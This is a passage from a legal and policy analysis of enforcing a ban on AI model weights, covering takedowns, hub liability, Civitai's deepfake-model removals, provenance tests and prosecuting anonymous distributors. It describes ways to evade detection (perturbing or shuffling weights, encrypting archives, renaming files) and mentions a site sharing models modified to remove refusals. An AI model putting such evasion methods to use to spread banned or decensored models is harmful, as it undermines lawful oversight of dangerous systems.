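The procedure is quick because the host doesn't have to judge who is right and no court is involved unless the owner sues. It also puts anonymous uploaders at a disadvantage, because they have to identify themselves to contest a notice.

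Only the copyright owner or its agent can send a takedown notice. Moonshot published Kimi K3 for other people to copy, so it has no reason to ask for its removal, and the US government doesn't own the copyright. Takedown notices are mainly useful against leaks and people who break a restrictive licence.

There may be no copyright in model weights to enforce. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) gives two reasons. Copyright protects only what a human author created, and although developers choose the training data and methods, software sets the individual weights. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights look a lot like a method for turning inputs into outputs.

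Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from object code, which copyright covers even though people can't easily read it either. They argue that object code is normally a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. A developer's claim to the weights as a compilation of its training data would also be weak, because taking everything available on the internet involves little creativity and most of the data belongs to other people.

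These arguments are close to the ones against treating weights as speech. If a government persuades a court that weights are a functional tool with no author, it will find a ban easier to defend, but it will also weaken the developer's right to get a leaked model taken down.

In March 2023, after its LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent takedown notices to unofficial repositories hosting the model. It gave up as copies multiplied and some people contested the notices. No court had to decide whether Meta owned the weights.

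### What protects the host

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If someone uses a model from Hugging Face to rob a bank, the bank would probably lose a lawsuit against Hugging Face for hosting the model. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws, so a state that passed a version of New Jersey's gun-file law for model weights could prosecute the uploader but would have trouble enforcing the law against the hub.

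Section 230's protection doesn't extend to federal criminal law or copyright. Congress could therefore leave Section 230 unchanged and make it a federal crime to knowingly host a banned model. It could also create a civil duty to remove such models and specify that Section 230 is no defence.

In copyright law, a safe harbour protects hosts from damages over users' files if they follow the takedown procedure and close the accounts of repeat infringers. They don't have to search for infringing files. A host that ignores a notice loses the safe harbour, but the copyright owner still has to prove that the host is liable, and the Supreme Court made that harder in *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026).

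Cox, an internet provider, received at least 163,148 infringement notices over two years and cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. A jury awarded the music companies that sued it $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Cox was not liable for contributing to its customers' infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is liable only if it intended the infringement, meaning that it encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have kept a broader test, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc.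 v. Sony Music* (2026).

A general model hub isn't tailored to infringement, so a developer whose leaked weights stay online after a notice probably has a weaker claim against the hub than it had before the *Cox* ruling. Hubs may still face more legal risk than Cox did, because they store the files on their own servers, while Cox only provided the connection. The ruling interprets copyright law, so it wouldn't stop Congress from making hubs liable for banned weights they know about.

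The Take It Down Act of 2025 is closer to what such a law might look like. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, websites that mainly carry users' posts have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

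The Act covers images but not the models that produce them. A woman could get sample pictures of her removed from a model's page while the model stayed up. But the 48-hour deadline and the search for identical copies would also work quite well for a list of banned weights.

### Civitai's removals

A hub can also remove a model because it breaks the hub's own rules. The First Amendment doesn't restrict private companies, and Section 230 protects most of their decisions to remove content. The clearest example is Civitai, a hub for image models where thousands of people shared models for making fake pictures of celebrities.

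*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022. Most of the models were small add-on files called LoRAs. Someone with a powerful home computer can make one in about 15 minutes from 20 pictures.

The researchers also checked 15,349 of the more popular variants of two families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged whether each variant was meant to depict a real person from its name and description, without generating any images. They found 1,884 models meant to depict real people on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face, and about 96% of these depicted women. The true numbers could be higher, since this method misses models whose names and descriptions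 don't indicate a real person.

At the time, Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people on its site, but not models that could make them. It was stricter about child abuse images, and reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for making them and removing roughly five to ten models a month. The Oxford researchers found no models on either hub for making photorealistic images of children, so the stricter rule seems to have worked fairly well.

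Civitai then tightened its rules on real people under pressure from payment companies. It had already made content that used real people's likenesses harder to find and stopped paying people for it (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). In May 2025 it lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer buy its currency or start a membership by card (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month it banned all models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws in the United States and Europe (404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

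Civitai gave makers a short warning before deleting at least 50,000 of their models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. By July, more than 5,000 were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They had names like "Test model", so nobody could find them by searching for a celebrity's name. The users who saved them ran a separate website where people could enter a model's old name and get its new address.

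Hugging Face's policy banned sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people in it. Hawkins and colleagues thought the policy probably also ruled out any model of a real person who had not consented, but 404 Media found nothing in it that explicitly forbade such models. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the company removed some of the models after a journalist sent it their URLs, but left others up and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded most of them. Hugging Face had also enforced its rules unevenly before, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* found.

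Hugging Face had a list of addresses and still left some of the models online, so finding the files was not the main obstacle in this case. A law with a deadline and a fine would probably have got those models removed. Payment companies can put similar pressure on a hub that depends on card payments, but not on an archive that sells nothing.

### Recognising an exact copy

A cryptographic hash is a short string of letters and digits that a program calculates from a file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, even if their names differ, and the chance that two different files share one is negligible. The journalist at 404 Media traced the Hugging Face copies using a list of deleted models and their hashes from two researchers in Zurich.

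A hub can calculate a hash for every upload and compare it with a list of hashes of banned files. This takes little computation and almost never flags the wrong file. If Hugging Face had used the Zurich list, it could have blocked any unaltered copy at upload.

But hashing is also easy to evade. If someone changes a single number in K3 by a tiny amount, the model will work just as well and have a completely different hash. The compressed version of K3 also has a different hash, even though the person who posted it was not trying to hide anything. Someone who does want to hide the model can put the weights in an encrypted archive and share the password elsewhere, which also defeats the methods that examine the numbers.

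### How many derivatives a model has

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used information from uploaders to draw family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 146 derivatives over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's model, and most of the rest descended from one of those 18. Deleting IBM's model and every model that named it as a parent would therefore have left most of the derivatives online.

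Some families are much larger. FLUX.1-dev, an image model, had the most direct descendants. Hawkins and colleagues noted more than 3,000 variants of Flux on Hugging Face within months of its release.

These trees include only the relationships that uploaders disclosed. According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), Hugging Face doesn't require or check this information, and over 60% of its models name no parent. Licences don't identify the parent reliably either. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent model, often a more permissive one. To find undisclosed descendants, a hub has to examine the models themselves.

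### Comparing the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay very close to its parent's. Two models that started from different random weights don't have this similarity, even if their developers used the same training data.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a free tool, modelDNA, that uses this fact. It reads samples from the same positions in every model, about 100 to 300 megabytes from a 15-gigabyte model, and compares them with stored samples from 37 well-known base models. One of its measures is close to 1 when two sets of numbers follow the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A heavily compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. A tool like this could probably link the compressed K3 to its parent if it could read the file format.

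The tool was tested on real models whose developers had documented the parent. It identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in the main test and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. It missed SOLAR, a model whose makers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48. The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For one merge of three models, its estimates were within about one percentage point of the published shares.

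*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that gives an exact probability. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units in an arbitrary order. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Unit 5 in a fine-tuned copy still resembles the original's unit 5, whereas unit 5 in a separately trained model should resemble the original's unit 5 no more than the original's unit 900.

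The test shuffles the units of one model many times and counts how often a shuffled version matches the second model at least as well as the original does. If none of 999 shuffled versions does, the chance that unrelated models would match so well is at most 1 in 1,000. A faster version of the test can produce far smaller probabilities. It identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs formed by 21 models with the same architecture. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (pieces of text), more than a third as many as its parent was originally trained on.

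Someone who knows about this test can defeat it by shuffling the units before uploading the model. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second test that first works out which units correspond. It can handle shuffled models and models with different architectures, but it doesn't give an exact probability. The tool modelDNA counters shuffling by using quantities called singular values, which don't depend on the order of the units. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports an experiment with small language models in which a measure of this kind ranked a true descendant above an unrelated model only 73% of the time.

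### Comparing the answers

If a company runs a model on its own servers, investigators can't see the weights, but they can compare the model's answers with those of the banned model. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models the same random prompts and checked how often they chose the same next word or word fragment. If a model agreed with its suspected parent significantly more often than with any unrelated model in a comparison group, they counted it as a derivative.

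In trials on over 600 models, 90 to 95% of the models that the test identified as derivatives were derivatives, and it found 80 to 90% of all the derivatives. It was much less reliable when the comparison group was small or badly chosen. For example, a coding model may look like a derivative of another coding model if the comparison group has no others. The researchers didn't try the test on models whose answers had been deliberately disguised.

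The table shows how the three methods would probably cope with different changes.

| What the re-distributor did | Hash | Comparing weights | Comparing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed the file | Finds it | Finds it | Finds it |
| Compressed the model | Misses it | Usually finds it | Probably finds it |
| Fine-tuned the model | Misses it | Usually finds it | Usually finds it |
| Shuffled the units | Misses it | Simple comparisons miss it, but Zhu and colleagues' second test can find it | Finds it, because the answers stay the same |
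| Added layers | Misses it | modelDNA missed the one it tried | Unclear |
| Trained a new model on its answers | Misses it | Misses it | May find a resemblance, but this could be a coincidence |

The last row is distillation, which the White House accused Moonshot of using to build K3. A distilled model inherits none of the original's weights, so comparing weights can't reveal the connection. Enforcing a ban that extended to distilled models would require other evidence, such as records of the accounts that collected the original model's answers.

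### False alarms across a whole hub

Even if a test is right nearly every time, most of the models it flags can be false matches when a hub runs it on every model it has. In a hypothetical example, a hub scans 2 million models, 500 of which are derivatives of a banned model. If the test finds 95% of the derivatives and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other models, it flags 475 models correctly and about 2,000 incorrectly.

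| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 500 true derivatives | 475 | 25 |
| 1,999,500 other models | About 2,000 | About 1,997,500 |

The hub flags nearly 2,500 models, but only about one in five of them is banned. Automatically deleting every flagged model would take down about 2,000 lawful ones, including some that companies use in their products, and would still leave 25 banned ones up. If the false-alarm rate were 1 in 100,000, the hub would wrongly flag only about 20 models, and 96% of its flags would be correct.

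The modelDNA results can't show which of these rates is closer to the truth. A tool that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated models would get through 107 comparisons without an error about a third of the time, yet it would wrongly flag about 20,000 models on this hub. modelDNA's developers consider a false accusation the worst mistake it can make, so they built it to give no verdict when the evidence is unclear.

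Zhu and colleagues' first test is better suited to a large scan because the hub can choose the false-alarm rate. If the hub acts only on matches with less than a one-in-a-billion probability of arising by chance, it should almost never accuse an unrelated model. This guarantee depends on how the developer trained the banned model, but not on anything the uploader did. An uploader who shuffles the model's units can escape detection but can't cause a false accusation against someone else. However, the test works only on models with the same architecture as the banned one.

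A hub could therefore reasonably automate the removal of exact copies and of extremely strong matches on this test. A person should review weaker matches before the hub deletes them, and uploaders should be able to appeal. If the law fined hubs for every banned model they missed but not for wrongful removals, a cautious hub would probably delete all 2,500 flagged models, much as GitHub removed more of Tornado Cash's code than the sanctions required.

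### Proving descent in court

A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so a flag from a scan would not be enough by itself. In the example above, four out of five flags would be wrong. The same test is much more convincing if there is already good reason to suspect someone. If messages on a student's phone make it 50% likely that their model came from the banned one, a match raises the probability to about 99.9%.

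Before admitting expert evidence, federal judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong and whether other experts accept it. The exact probabilities from Zhu and colleagues' test would help, and *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method that keeps false attributions below a chosen rate. The makers of modelDNA claim less, describing their tool's results as "statistical consistency, not proof".

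A similarity score is also hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models. In July 2025, an anonymous group accused Huawei of deriving one of its models from Alibaba's, partly because a measure of the two models' weights had a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied it. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued for days about what the number meant until they saw that unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. The group's analysis then disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could repeat it. A prosecutor would need to preserve the files and let the defence run the test.

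The original developer's help can make the evidence stronger. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents exact tests that can work without the suspect model's weights but need at least part of the order in which training data was fed to the original model. An American developer whose model had leaked would probably provide this, but Moonshot would have little reason to help an American prosecutor convict someone of sharing K3.

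Even a perfect match may not settle whether a model is banned, because two models can be related without one being a copy of the other. Suppose a law bans the second version of a model but not the first, and someone posts a derivative of one of them. Both versions may resemble the derivative so closely that the test can't tell which one it came from. The modelDNA tool had this problem with two versions of a Mistral model, and it reports such cases as a tie.

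A test may be able to show that a banned model contributed 5% of a merged model, but legislators would have to specify whether 5% is enough for the ban to apply. Being derived from a banned model also doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since further training can remove abilities as well as add them. If Congress banned only models that could break into simulated power stations, the prosecutor would still have to test whether the file the accused posted could do so.

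## Can anonymous distributors be identified and prosecuted?

Deleting a banned model from a hub doesn't stop the uploader from posting it elsewhere. To stop that person, the authorities have to identify them, bring them to court and prove that they knew what they were sharing. The authorities could probably do this with an employee of an AI company or a hub user in the United States, but seldom with an anonymous user abroad. Nobody appears to have faced criminal charges over either of the two best-known leaks of model weights.

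### The leaks so far

In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, officials and members of civil-society groups. That March, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023), someone calling themselves "llamanon" posted a torrent of two of the models on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Nobody has publicly identified llamanon. The approval process gave Meta a list of suspects, but if everyone on it had received identical files, the leaked copy could not show who was responsible.

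In January 2024 a leaked Mistral model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reported that in most tests it did at least as well as Mistral's strongest open model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, and VentureBeat quoted him as saying that the copy was compressed and watermarked. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the file, and if each customer's copy has a different one, the company can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it. No charges appear to have followed. Prosecutors rarely pursue a theft that the victim treats lightly, and Mensch neither publicly named the employee nor demanded that Hugging Face remove the file. He instead suggested on its page that the uploader might credit Mistral.

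No comparable leak of a closed model's weights appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026, although people used the word "leak" for several other incidents:

- **gpt-oss, August 2025.** Pages for OpenAI's open-weight model appeared online shortly before its release and then vanished. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI's open-source AI model release is imminent* noted that the accounts featured members of OpenAI's own team, so there was no obvious culprit to look for.
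- **Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026.** A group used Anthropic's restricted model without permission, apparently through one of its vendors. Fortune (2026) quoted a security executive who thought this nearly inevitable, since thousands of people probably had access. The group could use the model, but nothing suggests that it had the weights.
- **Mistral, May 2026.** Hackers called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data and threatened to publish them if nobody bought them. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) identifies the group but no individual, and does not list weights among the stolen material.

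### From an upload to a name

Suppose Congress has made it a crime to knowingly distribute any model on an official list, and someone in Ohio is sharing a listed model by torrent. An investigator can detect this fairly easily. BitTorrent programs must exchange internet addresses to send each other data, so an investigator who joins the download can record the addresses of the people sharing the file. The investigator can also check that the file is the listed model.

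A members-only site makes distributors harder to identify. PyTorchKR's *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, describes a site that people can join only by invitation or approved application. At the end of November it listed 33 models, 23 of them modified to remove refusals. An investigator could read the public catalogue but would have to become a member to see who was sharing which models.

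The next step is to find the company that assigned the address. If it is a home internet provider, its records may show which customer had the address at that moment. American law doesn't generally require providers to keep such records, but officials can order a provider to preserve its existing records for 90 days and renew the order once. If the address belongs to a VPN service, investigators may be unable to identify the user, because some of these services keep no useful records.

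Even a good record identifies only the internet account holder. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit considered a suit by the makers of the film *The Cobbler* against a man whose IP address had been used to share it. He ran an adult care home where residents and visitors could use the same connection. The court held that being the account holder wasn't enough for a copyright suit to proceed.

Prosecutors can go further than a film company. With a subpoena, they can get a customer's name, payment details and connection times from a provider. To read private messages or seize a computer, they need a search warrant, which a judge will issue only if there is a fair probability of finding evidence. Evidence that an IP address shared the file would normally meet that standard. If a laptop in someone's bedroom contains the model, a torrent program and messages about the ban, it matters much less that other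 people used the same connection. But the case could easily end if the file is on a drive in the living room of a house shared by four students.

### The right to speak anonymously

A company whose weights have leaked can sue before it knows who is distributing them. It names the defendant as "John Doe" and asks the judge for permission to subpoena the provider for the distributor's identity. The provider usually warns its customer, who can oppose the subpoena anonymously. Mistral could have tried this over the Miqu leak. But a company needs its own legal claim to do this, and Moonshot has none against people who share K3 as its licence allows.

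The First Amendment gives Doe some protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court threw out a fine on a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, holding that authors may choose to remain anonymous. Courts have since developed tests for when a plaintiff can unmask someone online. The best known comes from *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), in which a software company wanted the name of a critic on a Yahoo message board. A New Jersey appeals court required the company to:

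- try to notify the critic and allow time for a response
- identify the exact statements it objected to
- produce enough evidence to support each part of its claim
- show that the strength of its case and its need for the name outweighed the critic's right to anonymity

Dendrite lost because it could not show that the posts had harmed it. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court kept the notice and evidence requirements but dropped the final balancing step.

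People who share files get less protection. In *Sony Music v. Does 1–40* (2004), a federal judge in New York accepted that sharing songs was speech to a limited extent, but let the record companies obtain the defendants' names. The companies had good evidence of infringement and no other way to identify the defendants, who could expect little privacy while openly offering files to strangers. Someone who shares weights without comment is in much the same position. A person who posted them with an essay attacking the ban would have a better argument for applying *Dendrite*. If courts decide that weights aren't speech, someone who shares them without comment may get no special protection.

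These tests apply to civil suits, and identifying an anonymous person is easier in a criminal investigation. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit made Glassdoor, a site where employees review their employers, identify anonymous reviewers to a grand jury investigating a government contractor. The court required only that the grand jury be acting in good faith. The right to anonymity would therefore hinder a company suing over a leak more than it would a prosecutor enforcing a criminal ban.

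### Records and suspects abroad

The location of the company that holds the records often matters more than the location of the user. Under a 2018 law, an American company must hand over data it controls even if the data are stored in Ireland. If someone in Brazil posts a banned model on an American hub, a prosecutor can get the account's email address and login history without Brazil's help.

When the records belong to a foreign company, the prosecutor normally has to use a mutual legal assistance treaty. The Justice Department sends the request to a central office in the other country, which may need a local court order to collect the evidence. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests from other countries to the United States took about ten months on average. Connection records may be gone by then, although many countries have agreed to preserve data quickly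 while a formal request is pending. China has a legal assistance agreement with the United States, but since 2018 it has forbidden companies to give evidence to foreign prosecutors without official permission.

Extraditing a distributor is harder than obtaining records. Extradition usually requires a treaty, and the United States has none with China. Most treaties also require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a serious crime in both countries, usually one punishable by more than a year in prison. In 2000, investigators traced the ILOVEYOU computer virus, which caused billions of dollars in damage, to a student in the Philippines. The country had no law against what he had done, so prosecutors there dropped the case and he could not be extradited.

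An American weight ban would run into the same problem until other countries passed similar laws. Suppose a man in Munich hacks into an American lab, steals its weights and posts them, and a woman in Berlin re-uploads the file. Hacking and theft of trade secrets are crimes in Germany, so the man's conduct would satisfy dual criminality. The woman has probably broken no German criminal law, unless the model was built for a criminal purpose. In any case, Germany doesn't extradite its own citizens outside the EU, though it could prosecute the man in its own courts.

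Extradition can take years, even from a friendly country. New Zealand police arrested Kim Dotcom in January 2012 over his file-hosting site Megaupload, but the justice minister did not sign his extradition order until August 2024, partly because of years of litigation over whether the American copyright charges matched crimes in New Zealand.

Sometimes the authorities can arrest a suspect who comes to the United States voluntarily, which works best when the suspect doesn't know they are wanted. In 2001, the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer charged over e-book software, while he was in Las Vegas for a conference.

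### The Linwei Ding case

Prosecutors have a much easier job when the suspect is an employee. Linwei Ding was a software engineer at Google who worked on the systems that run its AI data centres. He took confidential information about chips and software, not weights, but a case over stolen weights would probably begin the same way.

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the prosecutors' account. Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023 without Google noticing. In December 2023 Google detected another upload, made while he was in China. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own start-up.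 It then searched its logs and found the earlier uploads.

The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. The logs were detailed enough to reconstruct a year of copying, but they were useful only once someone had a reason to read them. If the search had happened slightly later, prosecutors might have had excellent evidence but nobody to try. The delay would matter even more for weights, because a thief could have put the file on the internet within days.

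In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts that August. Each count required proof that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, and the judge found the evidence insufficient. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quoted Chhabria describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

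The theft counts stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, put the restitution at nearly $190,000. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. According to the US Department of Justice, another engineer got 46 months for one count of the same crime after taking more than 3,600 files, including missile-detection technology, from a Californian company. Ding was appealing as of October, when the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google engineer*, counted five sanctioned entities. The sanctions at least put some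 pressure on companies that an American court could not easily reach.

The trade-secret offence covers an employee who sells a closed model's weights to a competitor. It is harder to apply to someone who leaks them out of principle, because prosecutors must prove that the leaker intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically. Prosecutors could argue that every company that downloads the file benefits. The offence is of little use against people who share the file later, because a trade secret that anyone can download soon loses that status, as the DVD association's did in *Bunner*.

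The federal anti-hacking law may not help much against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the law's ban on exceeding authorised access merely by misusing information they were entitled to look up. An engineer whose job includes handling the weights might therefore not break this law by leaking them.

### What the accused has to know

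Identifying a distributor doesn't guarantee a conviction. Prosecutors knew who had written PGP, but they closed that case without charges. Under a ban on distributing weights, much would depend on what the prosecutor must prove the accused knew or intended.

A federal criminal statute that uses the word "knowingly" normally requires knowledge of the facts, not of the law. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle whose owner said it had never fired automatically while he had it. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew of the features that made it a machine gun, but not that he knew the law required him to register it.

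*McFadden v. United States* (2015) is an even closer parallel because it concerned drugs that resemble those on an official list. The Supreme Court explained that prosecutors can prove knowledge by showing either that the accused knew the substance was illegal, even without knowing what it was, or that the accused knew what it was, even without knowing it was illegal. Applied to weights, this would cover someone who knows that a file is banned but not which model it is, and someone who knows that the file is K3 but not that K3 is banned. Only a law that said "wilfully", as the export offences do, would excuse the second person.

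Deliberate ignorance doesn't protect distributors either. Courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believe it is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, but not if they are merely careless.

The first person to publish a model's weights may know that the model is on the list. For example, a start-up founder might receive a letter with the official result of a safety test and notice that the model is now listed, then publish the weights that evening. The prosecutor would have to prove the publication and produce the letter. The founder could still argue that the law violates the First Amendment, or that the letter concerned a different version of the model. A leaker inside the company is a slightly harder case, because they may not have seen the test result even if they knew they had no right to publish the file.

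If a student uploads a fine-tuned, compressed version of the listed model under the name "garden-helper-7", the prosecutor must first prove that the law covers the file, and then that the student knew the fact that brings it under the law. If the law covers everything made from a listed model, the student must have known where the file came from, and a message such as "it's the banned one, I just changed the name" would prove it. If the law covers only models with a dangerous ability, the student must have known that the file had that ability. The same message is much weaker evidence of this, since the student may have thought that the fine-tuning had removed the ability.

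The new name is weak evidence by itself, because people often rename derivative models for innocent reasons. It becomes good evidence if the student changed the name the day after the ban began and told friends where to find the file. Someone who downloaded "garden-helper-7" and passed it on unchanged would have a strong defence.

People can distribute a file without meaning to, because BitTorrent programs normally upload while they download and often continue afterwards. The prosecutor would have to prove that the user knew both what the file was and that the program was sharing it. In *United States v. Shaffer* (2007), a federal appeals court upheld a man's conviction for distributing child abuse images that he had left in a shared folder. It compared him to the owner of a self-service petrol station, who distributes petrol even though the customers work the pumps. But Shaffer had admitted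 knowing that other people could take files from his computer. Someone who believed they were only downloading would have a defence, unless the law also banned possession.

Membership of a site like LibreAGI would make that defence very hard to believe. PyTorchKR explains that members earn credit for uploading, at four times the normal rate if theirs is the only copy. But the models could be lawful when a member joined and banned later. A member who left the program running and never heard about the ban might cite *Lambert v. California* (1957), in which the Supreme Court reversed a woman's conviction for failing to register with the police under a rule she had no reason to know about. Courts have read that case narrowly, and it would no longer help a member who had received a warning.

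A defendant could also argue that they sent each recipient only a small part of the file, and that a fragment of a model doesn't run. To rule out this defence, the statute would have to prohibit distributing part of a model, or helping others to assemble the whole.

### Who is within reach

| Distributor | Finding the person | Getting them to court | Proving knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named researcher | Immediate | Easy in the United States | Usually easy, because a paper or test report shows what they knew |
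| Hub account holder | Often possible from the hub's records, unless the account details are false | Depends on the country | Easy for a listed file under its own name, hard for a renamed derivative |
| Insider | Likely if the company keeps good logs and checks them | Likely if the arrest comes before the flight | Easy for the theft itself, harder for a motive such as helping a foreign government |
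| Domestic torrent user | Possible, but each case needs provider records and usually a search | Easy | Depends on messages, settings and how the person found the file |
| Foreign anonymous user | Unlikely without a mistake or help from a foreign government | Needs extradition, a local prosecution or a trip to the United States | Rarely comes before a court |

Insiders are probably the best targets for enforcement. They are often the only people who can leak a closed model, existing law already punishes the theft, and companies can make them easier to trace by watermarking each copy. Courts can also hold suspects in custody to keep them from leaving. In October 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* announced the arrest of an OpenAI employee charged with trying to intercept conversations, though the case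 did not concern model weights. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reported that he was ordered to remain in custody after prosecutors cited his resources and ties to Saudi Arabia.

Prosecutors can reach the operators of torrent sites more easily than the users. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers open models through links that it says "can never be taken down", and promises no single owner or point of failure. But the site has a domain name, a public X account and a login page, all of which depend on companies that keep records. If a ban made some of its models illegal, prosecutors could pursue whoever ran the site, and calling the site "un-bannable" would not help that person claim ignorance.

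## Would penalties change what individuals do, or only what firms do?

Governments could prosecute only a few of the people who share a banned model, so a ban would have to work mostly by deterring the rest. No government had tried a general ban by early December 2026, so the best evidence comes from other things people share or sell online, mainly pirated music and films and illegal drugs.

### Suing people who shared music

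In June 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents the big record companies, announced that it would sue individuals who shared songs. It filed its first 261 suits that September and had pursued about 35,000 people by the time it gave up the campaign in 2008. The announcement had some effect even before the RIAA filed any suits. InternetNews' *File-Sharing Dips After RIAA Threat* reported that the number of visitors fell by 15% at the file-sharing service Morpheus and by 16% at its rival iMesh in the week ending 6 July. That week included the Independence Day holiday, which may explain part of the drop.

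Bhattacharjee, Gopal and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity*, tracked how many files more than 2,000 people offered on a file-sharing network as the RIAA threatened and sued file sharers. The RIAA had said it would target heavy sharers, who cut back sharply. Lighter sharers also cut back. But plenty of music remained available, because a few people can keep a song in circulation.

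Surveys by the Pew Internet Project showed a similar drop among downloaders. In spring 2003, 29% of American internet users said they downloaded music. The share fell to 14% by the end of the year, then rose to 18% in February 2004. Some people may have stopped admitting it to phone interviewers. Bachmann (2007), in *Lesson Spurned?*, used Pew's data to study how users reacted to the lawsuits, and cited earlier research suggesting that most downloaders didn't think they were doing much wrong. If so, the suits deterred people through fear of being caught, which fades when nobody they know has received a letter.

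### Warnings in France

France tried a gentler approach. Under a 2009 law, an agency called Hadopi warned internet subscribers when someone used their connection to share copyrighted files. A subscriber who ignored two warnings could be fined up to €1,500 and, until 2013, lose internet access for up to a month.

The studies of this law disagree. Danaher, Smith and colleagues (2014) compared sales on Apple's iTunes store in France with sales in five other European countries. From spring 2009, when the French public became aware of the law, song sales were about 22% and album sales about 25% higher than the comparison predicted. The increase was largest for the most heavily pirated genres, which makes it harder to attribute to other causes such as the iPhone's popularity. Hadopi didn't send its first warnings until autumn 2010, so the law seems to have changed behaviour before anyone enforced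 it.

Other economists surveyed about 2,000 French internet users and found that the law had not made people less likely to pirate. The law covered only peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent, and some people who knew other pirates had moved to streaming and download sites that Hadopi didn't monitor. Both findings could be right if the law pushed some casual users towards iTunes while more committed ones switched to unmonitored sites.

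### Closing one site or many

In January 2012, American prosecutors shut down Megaupload, a site where people stored and shared files, many of them pirated films. Danaher and Smith (2014) looked at digital film sales and rentals in 12 countries over the following 18 weeks. They found that sales rose more where Megaupload had been more popular, and estimated that the shutdown raised three studios' digital revenues by 6.5 to 8.5%.

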